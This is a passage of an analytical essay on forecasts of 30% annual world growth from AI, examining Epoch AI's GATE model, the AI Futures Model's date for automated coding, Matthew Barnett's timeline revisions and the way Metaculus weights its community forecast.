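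$$W=\int_0^\infty u(c_t)\,e^{(g_L-\beta)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, *u* is the welfare it brings, and $g_L$ is population growth. The discount rate *β*, 5% a year by default, measures the household's impatience, and *η*, 1.45 by default, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each dollar spent on chips means a dollar less consumption now in exchange for more later.

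### From dollars to automated tasks

Effective compute is the stock of physical computation, *Q*, multiplied by the efficiency of software. Research raises both software efficiency and *H*, the computation that a dollar of chips performs in a year. The equation for hardware has the same form as the one for technology in the growth models:

$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt}=\theta_H H^{-\phi_H} I_H^{\lambda_H}$$

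$I_H$ is spending on hardware research, and $\theta_H$ is set so that the equation matches today's rate of progress. Software follows the same rule. Progress slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times today's level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

In GATE, software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI cites an estimated doubling time of eight months for language models, but chose a slower rate because it expects progress towards automating every task to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks. Cotra slowed her rate for the same reason, and her forecast of algorithmic progress turned out to be her largest error.

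The ratio *λ*/*φ* corresponds to *r* in the growth models, and software progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the ratio for software is above one. The model's documentation gives a ratio of 5.2 for hardware, which is Davidson's estimate, and 1.25 for software. The paper's default values for software, *λ* = 0.14 and *φ* = 0.32, give only 0.44. Epoch AI had lowered *λ* from 0.4 to 0.14 to allow for price effects, but the paper still derives *φ* from the old value.

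The planner can't buy unlimited chips at the usual price, because factories take about two years to build and their suppliers are hard to expand. If $I_q$ is the value of the new chips at ordinary prices, they actually cost

$$\frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

with *a* set at two years and *χ* at 4. Adding as many chips in one year as already exist costs ten times the ordinary price. Adding twice as many costs 39 times the ordinary price.

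A second rule converts computation into automated tasks. Let *C* be the effective compute in the largest training run, adjusted for the gain from letting AI think longer. With the default settings, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9\times\frac{\log_{10} C-30.6}{36.5-30.6}$$

between $10^{30.6}$ and $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. Below that range the share stays at 10%, and above it AI can do everything. At $10^{33.5}$ FLOP, for example, AI can do about 55% of tasks. The upper figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report. Longer thinking is worth up to about 300 times more training, so the training run itself has to reach about $10^{34}$ FLOP for full automation. The model's starting value for 2025 is $5\times10^{25}$.

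AI also has to be affordable to run. Under the model's default settings, an AI that replaces one worker needs $10^{15}$ FLOP a year for the easiest task and $10^{24}$ for the hardest. At the model's 2025 prices, the chips cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. The latter is far above the $15,000 per worker that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. Tasks that AI can do only by thinking for a long time cost even more, until a larger training run lowers the cost.

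### From automated tasks to output

World output is

$$Y = A\,E^{0.65}K^{0.35}, \qquad E=\left(\int_0^1 E_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *K* is ordinary capital and *E* is effective labour, which combines the work done on every task. On automated tasks $E_i$ counts people and AI workers together, and on the others it counts only people. The default *ρ* of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the tasks left to people hold back the rest. People can move freely to those tasks unless the user of the model switches this off.

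GATE holds technology outside computing, *A*, constant. As in Davidson's model, the feedback from output to ideas therefore operates only inside computing. Growth comes almost entirely from accumulating AI workers and machines, which probably makes growth in the model too slow. The model also lets AI do physical tasks without anyone building robots, which has the opposite effect.

### The default run

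In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, confirm the figure but call it extremely unlikely to be correct, although Ho works at Epoch AI and both helped to build the model. Growth in this run can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. As in Davidson's simulation, explosive growth arrives before full automation, so the lag from full automation to explosive growth is negative.

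In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell said the easiest way to get it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, but the usual rule about the previous peak would exclude the rebound. He also pointed out that average world growth this high requires most industries to speed up at once, including work such as cleaning and mining by hand. The IMF's latest forecast for world growth in 2027 is 3.4%.

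The investment figure is even further from reality. According to Potlogea and Ho, the optimal AI investment for 2025 under the default assumptions is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. (The post that launched *GATE* three months earlier gave nearly $20 trillion, or 20%.) Epoch AI estimates that the major AI firms spent $200 billion in 2024, and it uses that figure as the model's starting value. The planner would spend 125 times as much. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI had announced, equals a fiftieth of the planner's budget for one year.

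Most of the $25 trillion would go on overcoming shortages. The cost formula and the default stock of $10^{28}$ FLOP a year imply that spending it all on chips would buy only about four times as many as spending $200 billion. The planner still spends this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that sum every year. If the planner is certain that such AI will arrive, spending half of one year's wages to get it sooner can be worthwhile.

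### Why the best path isn't a forecast

In the default run, the planner knows in advance that enough computation will automate every task, how much it will take, and how fast research will pay off. Real investors don't have that certainty. The planner also acts for the whole world, whereas a real company has to consider whether a rival will copy its work, whether a government will tax its profits, and whether customers will buy. The model therefore calculates what would be best for a typical household if all the assumptions held, rather than what people will do.

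Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and considers the numbers much less reliable. The solution can also contain numerical errors, because the computer looks for the best plan by making small improvements to a trial plan, and with some settings it stops at a poor one. Epoch AI suggests checking for this by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the result changes a lot.

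GATE's planner gets 23% growth in 2027 by spending trillions of dollars in 2025. Nobody spent that much, so growth wouldn't follow that schedule even if every equation in the model were right.

### Changing one input at a time

In its documentation for the model, Epoch AI says the inputs that have mattered most in its experience are the training requirement, the range of computation over which automation takes place, and the returns to research on hardware and software. It promises a sensitivity analysis later. Even without a full set of runs, a rough calculation from the model's equations can show how much the date when growth reaches 30% depends on each input.

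Suppose AI workers are so plentiful that only the tasks left to people limit output, and that ordinary capital stays fixed. If the automated share rises steadily and AI will be able to do everything in *τ* years, automation adds growth at a rate of

$$g=\frac{0.65\,(1-\rho)/|\rho|}{\tau}$$

Growth speeds up as *τ* shrinks because people crowd into fewer remaining tasks. With the default *ρ*, the formula becomes *g* = 1.65/*τ*. Growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.262, so the economy passes that rate about 6.3 years before full automation, or when AI begins to take over more tasks, if that is later.

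The table assumes that effective compute in the largest training run grows tenfold a year from the start of 2025, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured.

| Input changed | Years to full automation | Years to 30% growth | Change in the date of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.4 | |
| Training requirement of $10^{33}$ FLOP | 4.8 | 0.8 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Training requirement of $10^{41}$ FLOP | 12.8 | 6.5 | About 4 years later |
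| Much poorer substitution between tasks (*ρ* = −5) | 8.3 | 5.3 | About 3 years later |
| Nobody can change tasks | 8.3 | 4.5 | About 2 years later |
| Effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year | 16.6 | 10.3 | About 8 years later |

The dates are too early. AI workers for difficult tasks are expensive at first, so growth in GATE passes 30% only once AI does at least half of all tasks. The differences between the rows are more informative. The two training requirements are the ends of Epoch AI's range, and −5 is the most pessimistic *ρ* it considers plausible. Poor substitution delays 30% growth but doesn't prevent it. Even if people also can't change tasks, growth in this formula still passes 30% about six months before full automation.

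The growth of computation has the largest effect in the table. The 3.2-fold annual rate compounds to a 100,000-fold increase in a decade, the trend Epoch AI used when it chose the range over which automation takes place. Adjustment costs and investors' uncertainty affect the date by changing this rate. For $25 trillion, the planner gets about 2.2 times as many chips in the first year if *χ* is 3 instead of 4, and 40% fewer if *χ* is 5. At tenfold annual growth, that first-year difference moves the date about four months earlier if *χ* is 3 and about three months later if *χ* is 5, and the shift grows if the costs stay different every year.

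Uncertainty has less effect on computation than on spending. Potlogea and Ho ran a version in which investors gave equal odds to full automation and to AI getting stuck at 30% of tasks, and also undervalued research because competitors benefit from it too. Together these two changes cut initial spending from 24% of world output to about 15%. Because adjustment costs are so steep, cutting the budget by more than a third reduces the number of chips by only about an eighth, again assuming that all the money goes on chips. If the shortfall stayed at an eighth, it would delay automation by less than a month.

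Undervaluing research by itself hardly changed spending, which the equations also help to explain. The planner treats $10 of research as if it were worth $1, but research spending enters the equation for progress with an exponent of only 0.14, so its apparent effect falls by just 28%. Companies that expected to keep a tenth of the value of their discoveries would probably cut back far more.

Potlogea and Ho also combined both of these changes with the assumption that nobody can change tasks. Growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive only around full automation. Investors in these runs are unsure whether AI will reach full automation, but in the simulation it always does. The runs therefore help estimate the lag, but they can't lower the probability of explosive growth in the way that a real chance of AI getting stuck would.

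If AI got stuck at 30% of tasks and nobody could change jobs, the default *ρ* would limit effective labour to 1.7 times its original amount. Even if capital grew in proportion, that would allow only about two years of 30% growth, so the transition could take no longer than that and still count as explosive.

### What Epoch changed its mind about

Potlogea and Ho say that working on GATE changed their views in two ways. They now think rapid growth can happen under a wider range of conditions, because bottlenecks did less to prevent it than they expected. They also think the world may be investing too little in AI.

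They don't give a new probability or date, but they consider it miscalibrated to put the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%. They recommend optimism about growth with moderate confidence, and say they find the views of confident sceptics increasingly puzzling. This is all compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate of "about as likely as not", so it doesn't show how far the probability moved.

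The argument contains almost no new evidence about AI. It takes the training requirement from Cotra, the returns to hardware research from Davidson, and the estimates of substitution between tasks that Erdil and Besiroglu had used. Potlogea and Ho combined these, ran the model, and found more dramatic consequences than they had expected. People can reasonably change their minds this way, since nobody sees all the consequences of their assumptions at once. But the result isn't independent support for the assumptions, and someone who doubts that a single elasticity describes the whole economy has little reason to change their view.

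The change concerns the economic parts of the forecast. Running GATE could show Epoch AI that growth might pass 30% while people still did at least a third of the work, which would shorten the lag and might raise the conditional growth probability. It couldn't show that full automation was likely, because in GATE all tasks become automatable by assumption if computation grows enough.

The case that investment is too low is weaker. GATE's best plan calls for 125 times actual spending, so either investors are making an enormous mistake or the model leaves out something they know. Potlogea and Ho accept both possibilities and don't know which explains more of the gap, but they still treat the result as some evidence of underinvestment. It is also evidence against the model, and so against its growth results, which depend on the same investment. GATE also leaves out AI's harmful side effects,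 which Potlogea and Ho say have to be weighed against any benefit from faster investment. If those are large, spending less than GATE's plan could be right.

### Objections from both directions

Economists and AI researchers have criticised GATE for opposite reasons. An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI praised it for separating hardware from software, since better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. The reviewer was less happy with the fixed *ρ*, because AI may at first complement experts by doing their routine work and later replace or supervise them. The reviewer thought that some of the model's main qualitative results might not hold if *ρ* changed over time.

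Benzell and Fradkin similarly objected that a single elasticity makes trimming a hedge as good a substitute for driving a bus as any other task is. They also thought that Epoch AI had modeled computation in too much detail and the link between computation and jobs in too little, even though most of the uncertainty lies in that link. Fradkin gave the transcript of their podcast as an example. Software now produces it almost unaided, but without the software they would probably have gone without a transcript, so automating the task added little to output.

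Benzell also mocked the assumption that AI had already automated 10% of tasks, saying he had no idea where it came from. Epoch AI chooses the figure that makes spending on computation in the model match its actual share of world output, which fits the model to a total but doesn't measure what AI can do.

Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative because AI in the model can speed up research only by enlarging the economy, which then funds more research. AI can't rapidly improve its own software while the rest of the economy stays roughly the same. Potlogea and Ho say that in GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. The model therefore lacks the step that matters most to anyone who expects automated AI research to start the transition, as Cotra did by 2022.

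Another problem is that GATE doesn't limit the size of a training run, though it does limit the heat that all the world's chips can give off. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and a colleague which found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond a threshold somewhere between $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ FLOP. By default, full automation in the model needs a training run of about $10^{34}$ effective FLOP. Even if software reached its ceiling and became 10,000 times as efficient, that run would need about $10^{30}$ physical FLOP, which is within that range.

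Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE is least reliable close to full automation and afterwards. Training is valuable in the model almost entirely because it increases the share of tasks that AI can do, so the planner stops training once AI can do all of them. Real developers would have good reason to continue, since a better AI might do things that no person can. This problem matters less for the default run, where growth passes 30% well before full automation, than for Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, where growth passes 30% at about the point where the model stops being realistic.

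*GATE* lists improvements for later versions, including technological progress outside computing, limits on data, competition between firms, and workers who need time to change jobs. A version with competing firms could also calculate wages and interest rates. Forecasters could compare these with market prices to test the model years before GWP growth reached 30%.

### Dating automated coding instead

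The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, does not include world output. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues use it to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They also use it to estimate how long it would then take to reach an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

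The original version relied on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Its authors were never sure what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They also disagreed about how sharply the trend would accelerate, which could change the forecast date a great deal. In a 2026 update they added two other ways of estimating the date and gave the most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

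The simplest form of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If *U* is the present speed-up, $U^*$ is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and the quantity *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then the wait in months is

$$D\times\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. These give a wait of about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which researchers find hard to measure.

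| Present speed-up | Source | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | 13 |

METR thought that its study understated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The company's employees probably overstate it. The remaining range spans almost three years, but better measurements of how programmers work could narrow it. Nobody can make similar measurements of the training requirement for automating every task.

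The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues extend that relationship to the revenue they guess a company would have when it first built an automated coder. The method still uses economic data, but as a sign of what AI can do, whereas economic growth is an output of GATE.

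The 2026 update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier overall. It also compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo had helped to write, and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the speed described there. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, did not fully trust the model and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

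The same update based all the dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible. The model's supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but in practice the authors hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. A difference between dates given before and after the update may therefore reflect the changed assumption as well as changed views about AI. Because the new dates ignore regulation, they are also less suitable as the first step towards a forecast of actual growth.

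Forecasters can check a date for automated coding sooner than a date for GWP growth, and they can revise it every few months as new measurements come in. Forecasting automated coding also avoids the argument about substitution between tasks. But such a forecast doesn't include the probability that growth follows once the AI exists, or how long it would take.

Automating coding alone would add little to world output. If programming accounted for, say, 2% of the world's labour, unlimited free programming would raise output once, by about 3%, assuming GATE's default substitution between tasks and no change in capital. To produce 30% growth, automated coders would have to speed up AI research until AI could do most other work too. The AI Futures Model covers part of that chain, from coding to research to expert-level AI, in more detail than GATE does.

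In the AI Futures Model, computation grows along a path that its authors supply, and AI doesn't help to design or build chips. They use judgement to make up for this. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, shortens his estimate of the interval between the automated coder and expert-level AI, partly because he expects automation in the wider economy to speed things up. Halstead sets a maximum length for the interval in each simulation, choosing at random between two years, five years, ten years and no limit. GATE calculates this economic feedback from investment and output, but doesn't model AI researchers improving software directly.

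## Matthew Barnett's revision at a fixed 30% threshold

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher who also took the other side of Caplan's bet, forecast the arrival of transformative AI in *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022). He gave a median of about 2047 and a mode (the single most likely year) of around 2035. He defined the arrival as the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30% from its previous peak, "or an event of comparable significance".

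Under the last clause, outcomes other than growth can count. Barnett explained in the comments that AI would qualify if it radically changed how people live or drove them extinct. Extinction would end economic growth, so it would not fulfill a forecast of growth alone. His date is for whichever event comes first, so his median for 30% growth alone can't be earlier than 2047.

### What he had believed before

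Barnett doesn't seem to have published a date for 30% growth earlier in 2022. That April, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026. The seven included a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run, high scores on several benchmarks and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 2026 and three to one in their own favour for 2030.

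Some readers thought even odds on such achievements already implied short timelines. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy. He expected to lose the 2030 bet, but it was worth taking if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

After a breakthrough on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. But he moved his overall AGI median by only a few years, because he had looked at the problems and found many of them simple. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

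After conceding, Barnett gave the closest thing to a previous forecast for 30% growth. He said that over the previous two years his median for something that would "radically transform the human condition" had moved from about 2070 to 2047, while his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved only from about 2030 to 2025. He probably thought of the first milestone as much the same event as 30% growth, since his median for that is also 2047. But 2070 is a rounded figure from memory, so the size of the revision can only be put at roughly two decades.

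### His reasons

Barnett listed five reasons for the change and then discussed regulation separately.

| Reason | Kind of change | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Language models could reason over long sequences better than he had thought | Evidence about AI | Capability date |
| His own model gave a median of 2037 | New calculation | Capability date |
| AI might speed up AI research | Further thought | Capability date |
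| Scaling paid off more than he had assumed, and training budgets could reach $10 billion to $100 billion | Further thought about technology and investment | Capability date |
| Almost everyone else had moved to earlier dates | Other people's opinions | Not specified |
| Regulation would cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, not 20 | Political judgement | Mostly the lag |

Even the first reason was only partly new information. ChatGPT had come out less than a week earlier, and Barnett said it changed his view more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. But he thought it had revealed abilities that GPT-3 already had. GPT-3's replies had often been incoherent when he tried to get dialogue out of it, and he now blamed his prompts. He had also built a trend model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, but hadn't trusted it.

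The fifth reason risks counting the same evidence twice. If other people revised their forecasts because they had also been using ChatGPT, their revisions gave Barnett little new evidence. He allowed for a bandwagon effect and still thought a substantial update was right. He also noticed that people who already expected transformative AI within 5 to 15 years had mostly not changed their forecasts, so opinions were converging on the early dates.

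### From 2037 to 2047

Barnett's model gave a median of 2037 and a mode of 2029 if nothing delayed AI. He then allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". He didn't publish how he calculated these adjustments, but a simple reconstruction comes close to his final forecast.

Suppose that the waiting time from the start of 2023 follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Its median is 14 years and its mode is 6, which fixes the spread:

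$$\sigma = \sqrt{\ln\frac{\text{median}}{\text{mode}}} = \sqrt{\ln\frac{14}{6}} \approx 0.92$$

If the 15% is the probability that the transformation never happens, the overall median is 2040, the year when the model's own probability reaches 59% (0.5/0.85). Adding a regulatory delay spread evenly between 3 and 10 years moves the median to 2047.

| Version of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| Model without delays | 2037 |
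| With a 15% chance of basic error | 2040 |
| With the error and a delay of 3 to 10 years | 2047 |
| The same, with a 5% chance that a catastrophe prevents the transformation | 2048 |
| With the error and a delay of 20 years | 2060 |
| With the error, a delay of 3 to 10 years, and a tenth of transformations bringing no 30% growth | 2050 |

The 5% and the tenth are made-up figures. The date in the last row is for growth alone, so including the clause about comparable events could easily change it by a few years.

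The mode can partly distinguish the effect of a delay from that of a possible basic error. A delay moves the mode later, while a chance of error lowers every year's probability in the same proportion and leaves the mode unchanged. Barnett's mode moved from 2029 to about 2035, a shift of about six years, which is close to the middle of his range for regulatory delay.

One reader objected that a mode around 2035 was implausibly early for a median of 2047, and guessed that 2040 was more likely than 2035 to be the year. Barnett agreed that the mode looked much too early but said that his model produced a very skewed distribution. The mode is a poor guide to when to expect the event, because even the most likely year has only about a 4% chance in the reconstruction.

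The row with a 20-year delay combines his old view of regulation with his new view of everything else, and its median is about 2060. This suggests that changing his mind about regulation accounts for about 13 of the 23 years between 2070 and 2047, although he listed it after five other reasons. The estimate assumes that he recalled the 2070 date correctly and that it included the full 20-year delay.

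### Regulation as a separate delay

Rules on the use of AI lengthen the lag without moving the capability date. A government might let companies train whatever they like but forbid an AI to prescribe drugs, approve loans or manage staff without a person's consent. If *C* is the capability date, *A* the years that firms would need to adopt AI anyway, and *R* the further years that rules on its use add, growth arrives at

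$$G = C + A + R$$

in the cases where it comes at all. Only the extra time belongs in *R*. If hospitals need five years to reorganise and regulators spend the same five years approving the system, *R* is zero.

A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a reason why *R* might be large. The reader argued that to transform the economy, AI would probably have to take over much of management and make many decisions without human approval, and doubted that politicians, voters and ethics committees would allow this.

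Some rules would change *C* instead. Commenters on Barnett's post discussed taxing GPUs, the chips used for training. One estimated that a worldwide 100% surtax would delay AGI by only months, because effective compute doubles more than once a year. Doubling the price halves the compute a budget buys, and one doubling of effective compute makes up the loss. That doubling takes about six and a half months at the growth rate in Cotra's model and three and a half at Epoch's later estimate.

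Another commenter gave more than a 10% chance to "draconian controls" that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. A 99% cut is a hundredfold loss, which growth would make up in about three and a half years at the slower of those two rates, or two years at the faster. A one-off restriction of this kind shifts the curve to the right without flattening it. The delay would be longer if the shortage of chips also slowed experiments on algorithms or if governments kept tightening the limits, and shorter if countries outside the agreement built their own chips.

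The comments also include the objection that AI could become dangerous before anyone regulates it, since governments imposed strict rules on nuclear power only after the bomb existed. The reply was that AI, unlike the bomb, will do visible harm well before it is fully developed. That is a fair reason to expect rules, but it leaves open whether they would restrict research or only use.

This difference matters more for forecasting danger than the length of the delay does. One reader expected rules on deployment to have little effect on when AI could cause a catastrophe, which might happen while people still did most of the economy's work. Barnett wrote that AI could be general and dangerous well before it could push growth above 30%. Another reader thought he should therefore forecast risk instead of GDP. Barnett agreed that risk was probably the more important variable, but he called growth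 "the easy way out" and pointed out that if people lose control gradually, nobody can say exactly when it happened.

That reader also mentioned research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on how long important technologies take to show up in productivity figures. Barnett said this delay had been one of his main reasons for long timelines and still helped explain his median. But his stated adjustments don't include a separate number for it, and the reconstruction reaches 2047 without one. Either his allowance for slow adoption was small or he had already included it in the other terms.

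A fixed delay suits a ban that ends all at once. If regulators instead allow AI into one industry at a time, they also lower the conditional growth probability, for the same reason that slow adoption did in Davidson's ten-year example.

### The method behind the date

Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (February 2023) presents what appears to be the model behind the 2037 figure. He called it the Direct Approach because it estimates the training requirement from the performance of language models, without Cotra's comparisons with brains.

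A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. The Chinchilla research found that loss falls with the model's size *N* and its training data *D* roughly as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to experiments. The remainder, *δ* = *L* − *E*, determines how much text a perfect judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 1.76/*δ* tokens on average to become 90% sure. A human judge is slower by some factor *s*, so the model passes for human over roughly

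$$k = \frac{1.76\,s}{\delta}$$

tokens. Barnett's example of a transformative task is writing scientific papers of 3,000 to 10,000 words. If a paper runs to 10,000 tokens and *s* is 10, *δ* has to fall to about 0.002. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to get there.

The argument is that if nobody can distinguish a model's papers from good human ones, the model's papers can't be worse. But a model could also write better papers than people do and be easy to spot, so the method gives an upper limit on the compute required. Barnett's central estimate was $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered $10^{40}$ a reasonable hard maximum.

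Barnett expected the approach to turn out useless for forecasting, but thought existing models were probably worse. A reader pointed out that the scaling law does not account for data quality. Developers may already have used most existing scientific papers, and adding more web pages could lower the overall loss without making a model any better at science. Another reader put Barnett's range into Davidson's online model, which gave dates from 2029 to 2044, or 2027 to 2033 with double the returns to software research.

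Barnett soon lowered his own estimate to allow for the method's bias. In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from 2023, he centred the training requirement on $10^{32}$ FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI later turned the method into an online tool, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, with a warning that its outputs are not its authors' overall views.

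The Direct Approach estimates when a capable model will be trained, much as Cotra's calculation does, but it doesn't model the economy. Barnett treated that date as the date of 30% growth if there were no obstacles. In 2022, his only stated allowance for the possibility that AI would work but not bring explosive growth was whatever part of the 15% covered it.

### The date in 2025

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one reader predicted that Barnett's median would move at least five years earlier by the end of that year. Barnett answered that he was already trying to allow for a very impressive GPT-4. After conceding the bet in March, he repeated his median of 2047 and gave a mode of about 2034. He thought there was a good chance of a transformation in the 2030s without major delay, but possible regulation and war kept his median late.

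Two years later, Barnett discussed his dates with Ege Erdil, then a colleague at Epoch AI, in the podcast episode *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (2025). He put 30% growth about 20 years away or slightly more, in 2045 or a little later. He expected AI to be capable enough in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner, but he was only 70 to 80% sure that the growth would follow, even if AI matched people at everything and needed just $10^{15}$ FLOP per second to run.

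| | December 2022 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for 30% growth | About 2047 | About 2045 or slightly later |
| Median without delays, or for the capability | 2037 | 2035 to 2040, perhaps sooner |
| Stated reasons for the gap | Regulation, catastrophes, 15% chance of basic error | 20 to 30% chance that growth doesn't follow |
| Does a comparable event count? | Yes | Not mentioned |

The date had hardly moved, but Barnett now explained it differently. A conditional growth probability of 70 to 80% can account for the whole gap between the capability and growth medians. If the capability median is 12.5 years away and the waiting time is as spread out as in the 2022 reconstruction, the growth median is 17 to 21 years away even with no lag. That leaves little room for the 3 to 10 years of regulatory delay he had expected in 2022. He may have come to expect less delay, or he may have given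 a rounder number in conversation than he would have calculated.

The two dates also aren't for exactly the same event. Barnett didn't repeat the clause about comparable events or say in the conversation whether he meant American or global growth. If he meant world growth alone, his starting date for that event was later than 2047, perhaps around 2050, and he had moved by about five years instead of two.

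Barnett asked Erdil whether someone whose revisions all point the same way should "update all the way". A forecaster who expects to keep moving to earlier dates should move now, because today's probabilities should already include any change they can foresee. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. Since late 2023, he had shortened his estimate for AI able to do any remote job from 40 years to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. He gave progress in mathematics much less weight, because few people earn their living from it.

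Barnett recalled once placing 30% growth in the late 21st century. He made most of his revision between about 2021 and the end of 2022. His median moved by only a few years after that, even with the release of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The 2025 figure appears to be his latest explicit date for 30% growth.

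## Metaculus and market forecasts of the first year of 30% growth

Metaculus users revised their date for the first year of 30% growth far more than Barnett did. Their median moved from 2127 in early 2022 to 2050 by the middle of 2025, and then started to move later again.

The Metaculus question, which uses the 130%-of-previous-peak rule, opened on 30 August 2020. Users can forecast until January 2050, but the question may not resolve until its scheduled date of January 2201.

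The earliest dated forecast, from 28 February 2022, appears in *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Metaculus contest essay. The latest, from 26 February 2026, appears in the copy of a Metaculus page on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

| Reading | Median for 30% growth | Other points on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 2127 | 33% chance that it doesn't happen before 2199 |
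| July 2025 | October 2050 | |
| October 2025 | January 2055 | 25% by December 2035, 75% by 2123 |
| February 2026 | October 2059 | 25% by August 2038, 75% by 2134 |

If an unconfirmed reading of March 2051 for October 2024 is correct, almost all of the fall had happened by then. The rule stayed the same throughout, so a change of definition can't explain any of the fall.

The median forecast moved 72 years earlier between 2022 and October 2025, but the probability of 30% growth by the mid-2120s rose by only about 25 percentage points. In 2022 the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2127, and in October 2025 it gave a 75% chance by 2123. The median moved so far because in 2022 it lay far out in a long tail. The probability has since fallen slightly. The chance of 30% growth by January 2055 was 50% in October 2025 and about 44% four months later, based on linear interpolation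 between the quartiles.

### How a few people can move the median

Metaculus calculates its community prediction from the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. Under a formula that Metaculus has used, the standing forecasts line up from the oldest, *n* = 1, to the newest, and each gets a weight

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

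With 114 standing forecasts, the newest gets 5% of the total weight, nearly six times an equal share. The newest 13 together get half the weight, and the oldest 57 together get 3%. The formula weights forecasts by their order, not their age in days, so on a question that few people visit, the last forecaster can keep that 5% for months.

The growth question had 114 forecasters in both October 2025 and February 2026, so newcomers alone can't explain why the median date became almost five years later. But very few people need to have changed their minds. Suppose the combined probability is a weighted average, and two people with old forecasts replace them, one after the other, with forecasts that give 30% growth almost no chance before 2055. The combined probability of 30% growth before 2055 would drop from 50% to 47.5%, then to about 45%, which is nearly the whole change.

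The median can move even when nobody changes their opinion. Users can "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same values again, which makes it recent. If sceptics do this and optimists don't, the median moves later. Withdrawals can also move the median. In an example from Metaculus, Alex gives an event 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%. Expired forecasts would have the same effect.

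*Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that users can't size their bets, so someone making up a forecast counts as much as an expert. With recency weights, the made-up forecast can count for more than the expert's if it is newer. The quoted passage also includes the argument for a median, that one user with an absurd forecast can't move the result far.

The shift between October and February may still reflect a real change of opinion. The lower quartile moved almost three years later and the upper quartile eleven years later. But about a dozen people carry half the weight, so a move of four or five years is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

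### The gap between transformative AI and growth

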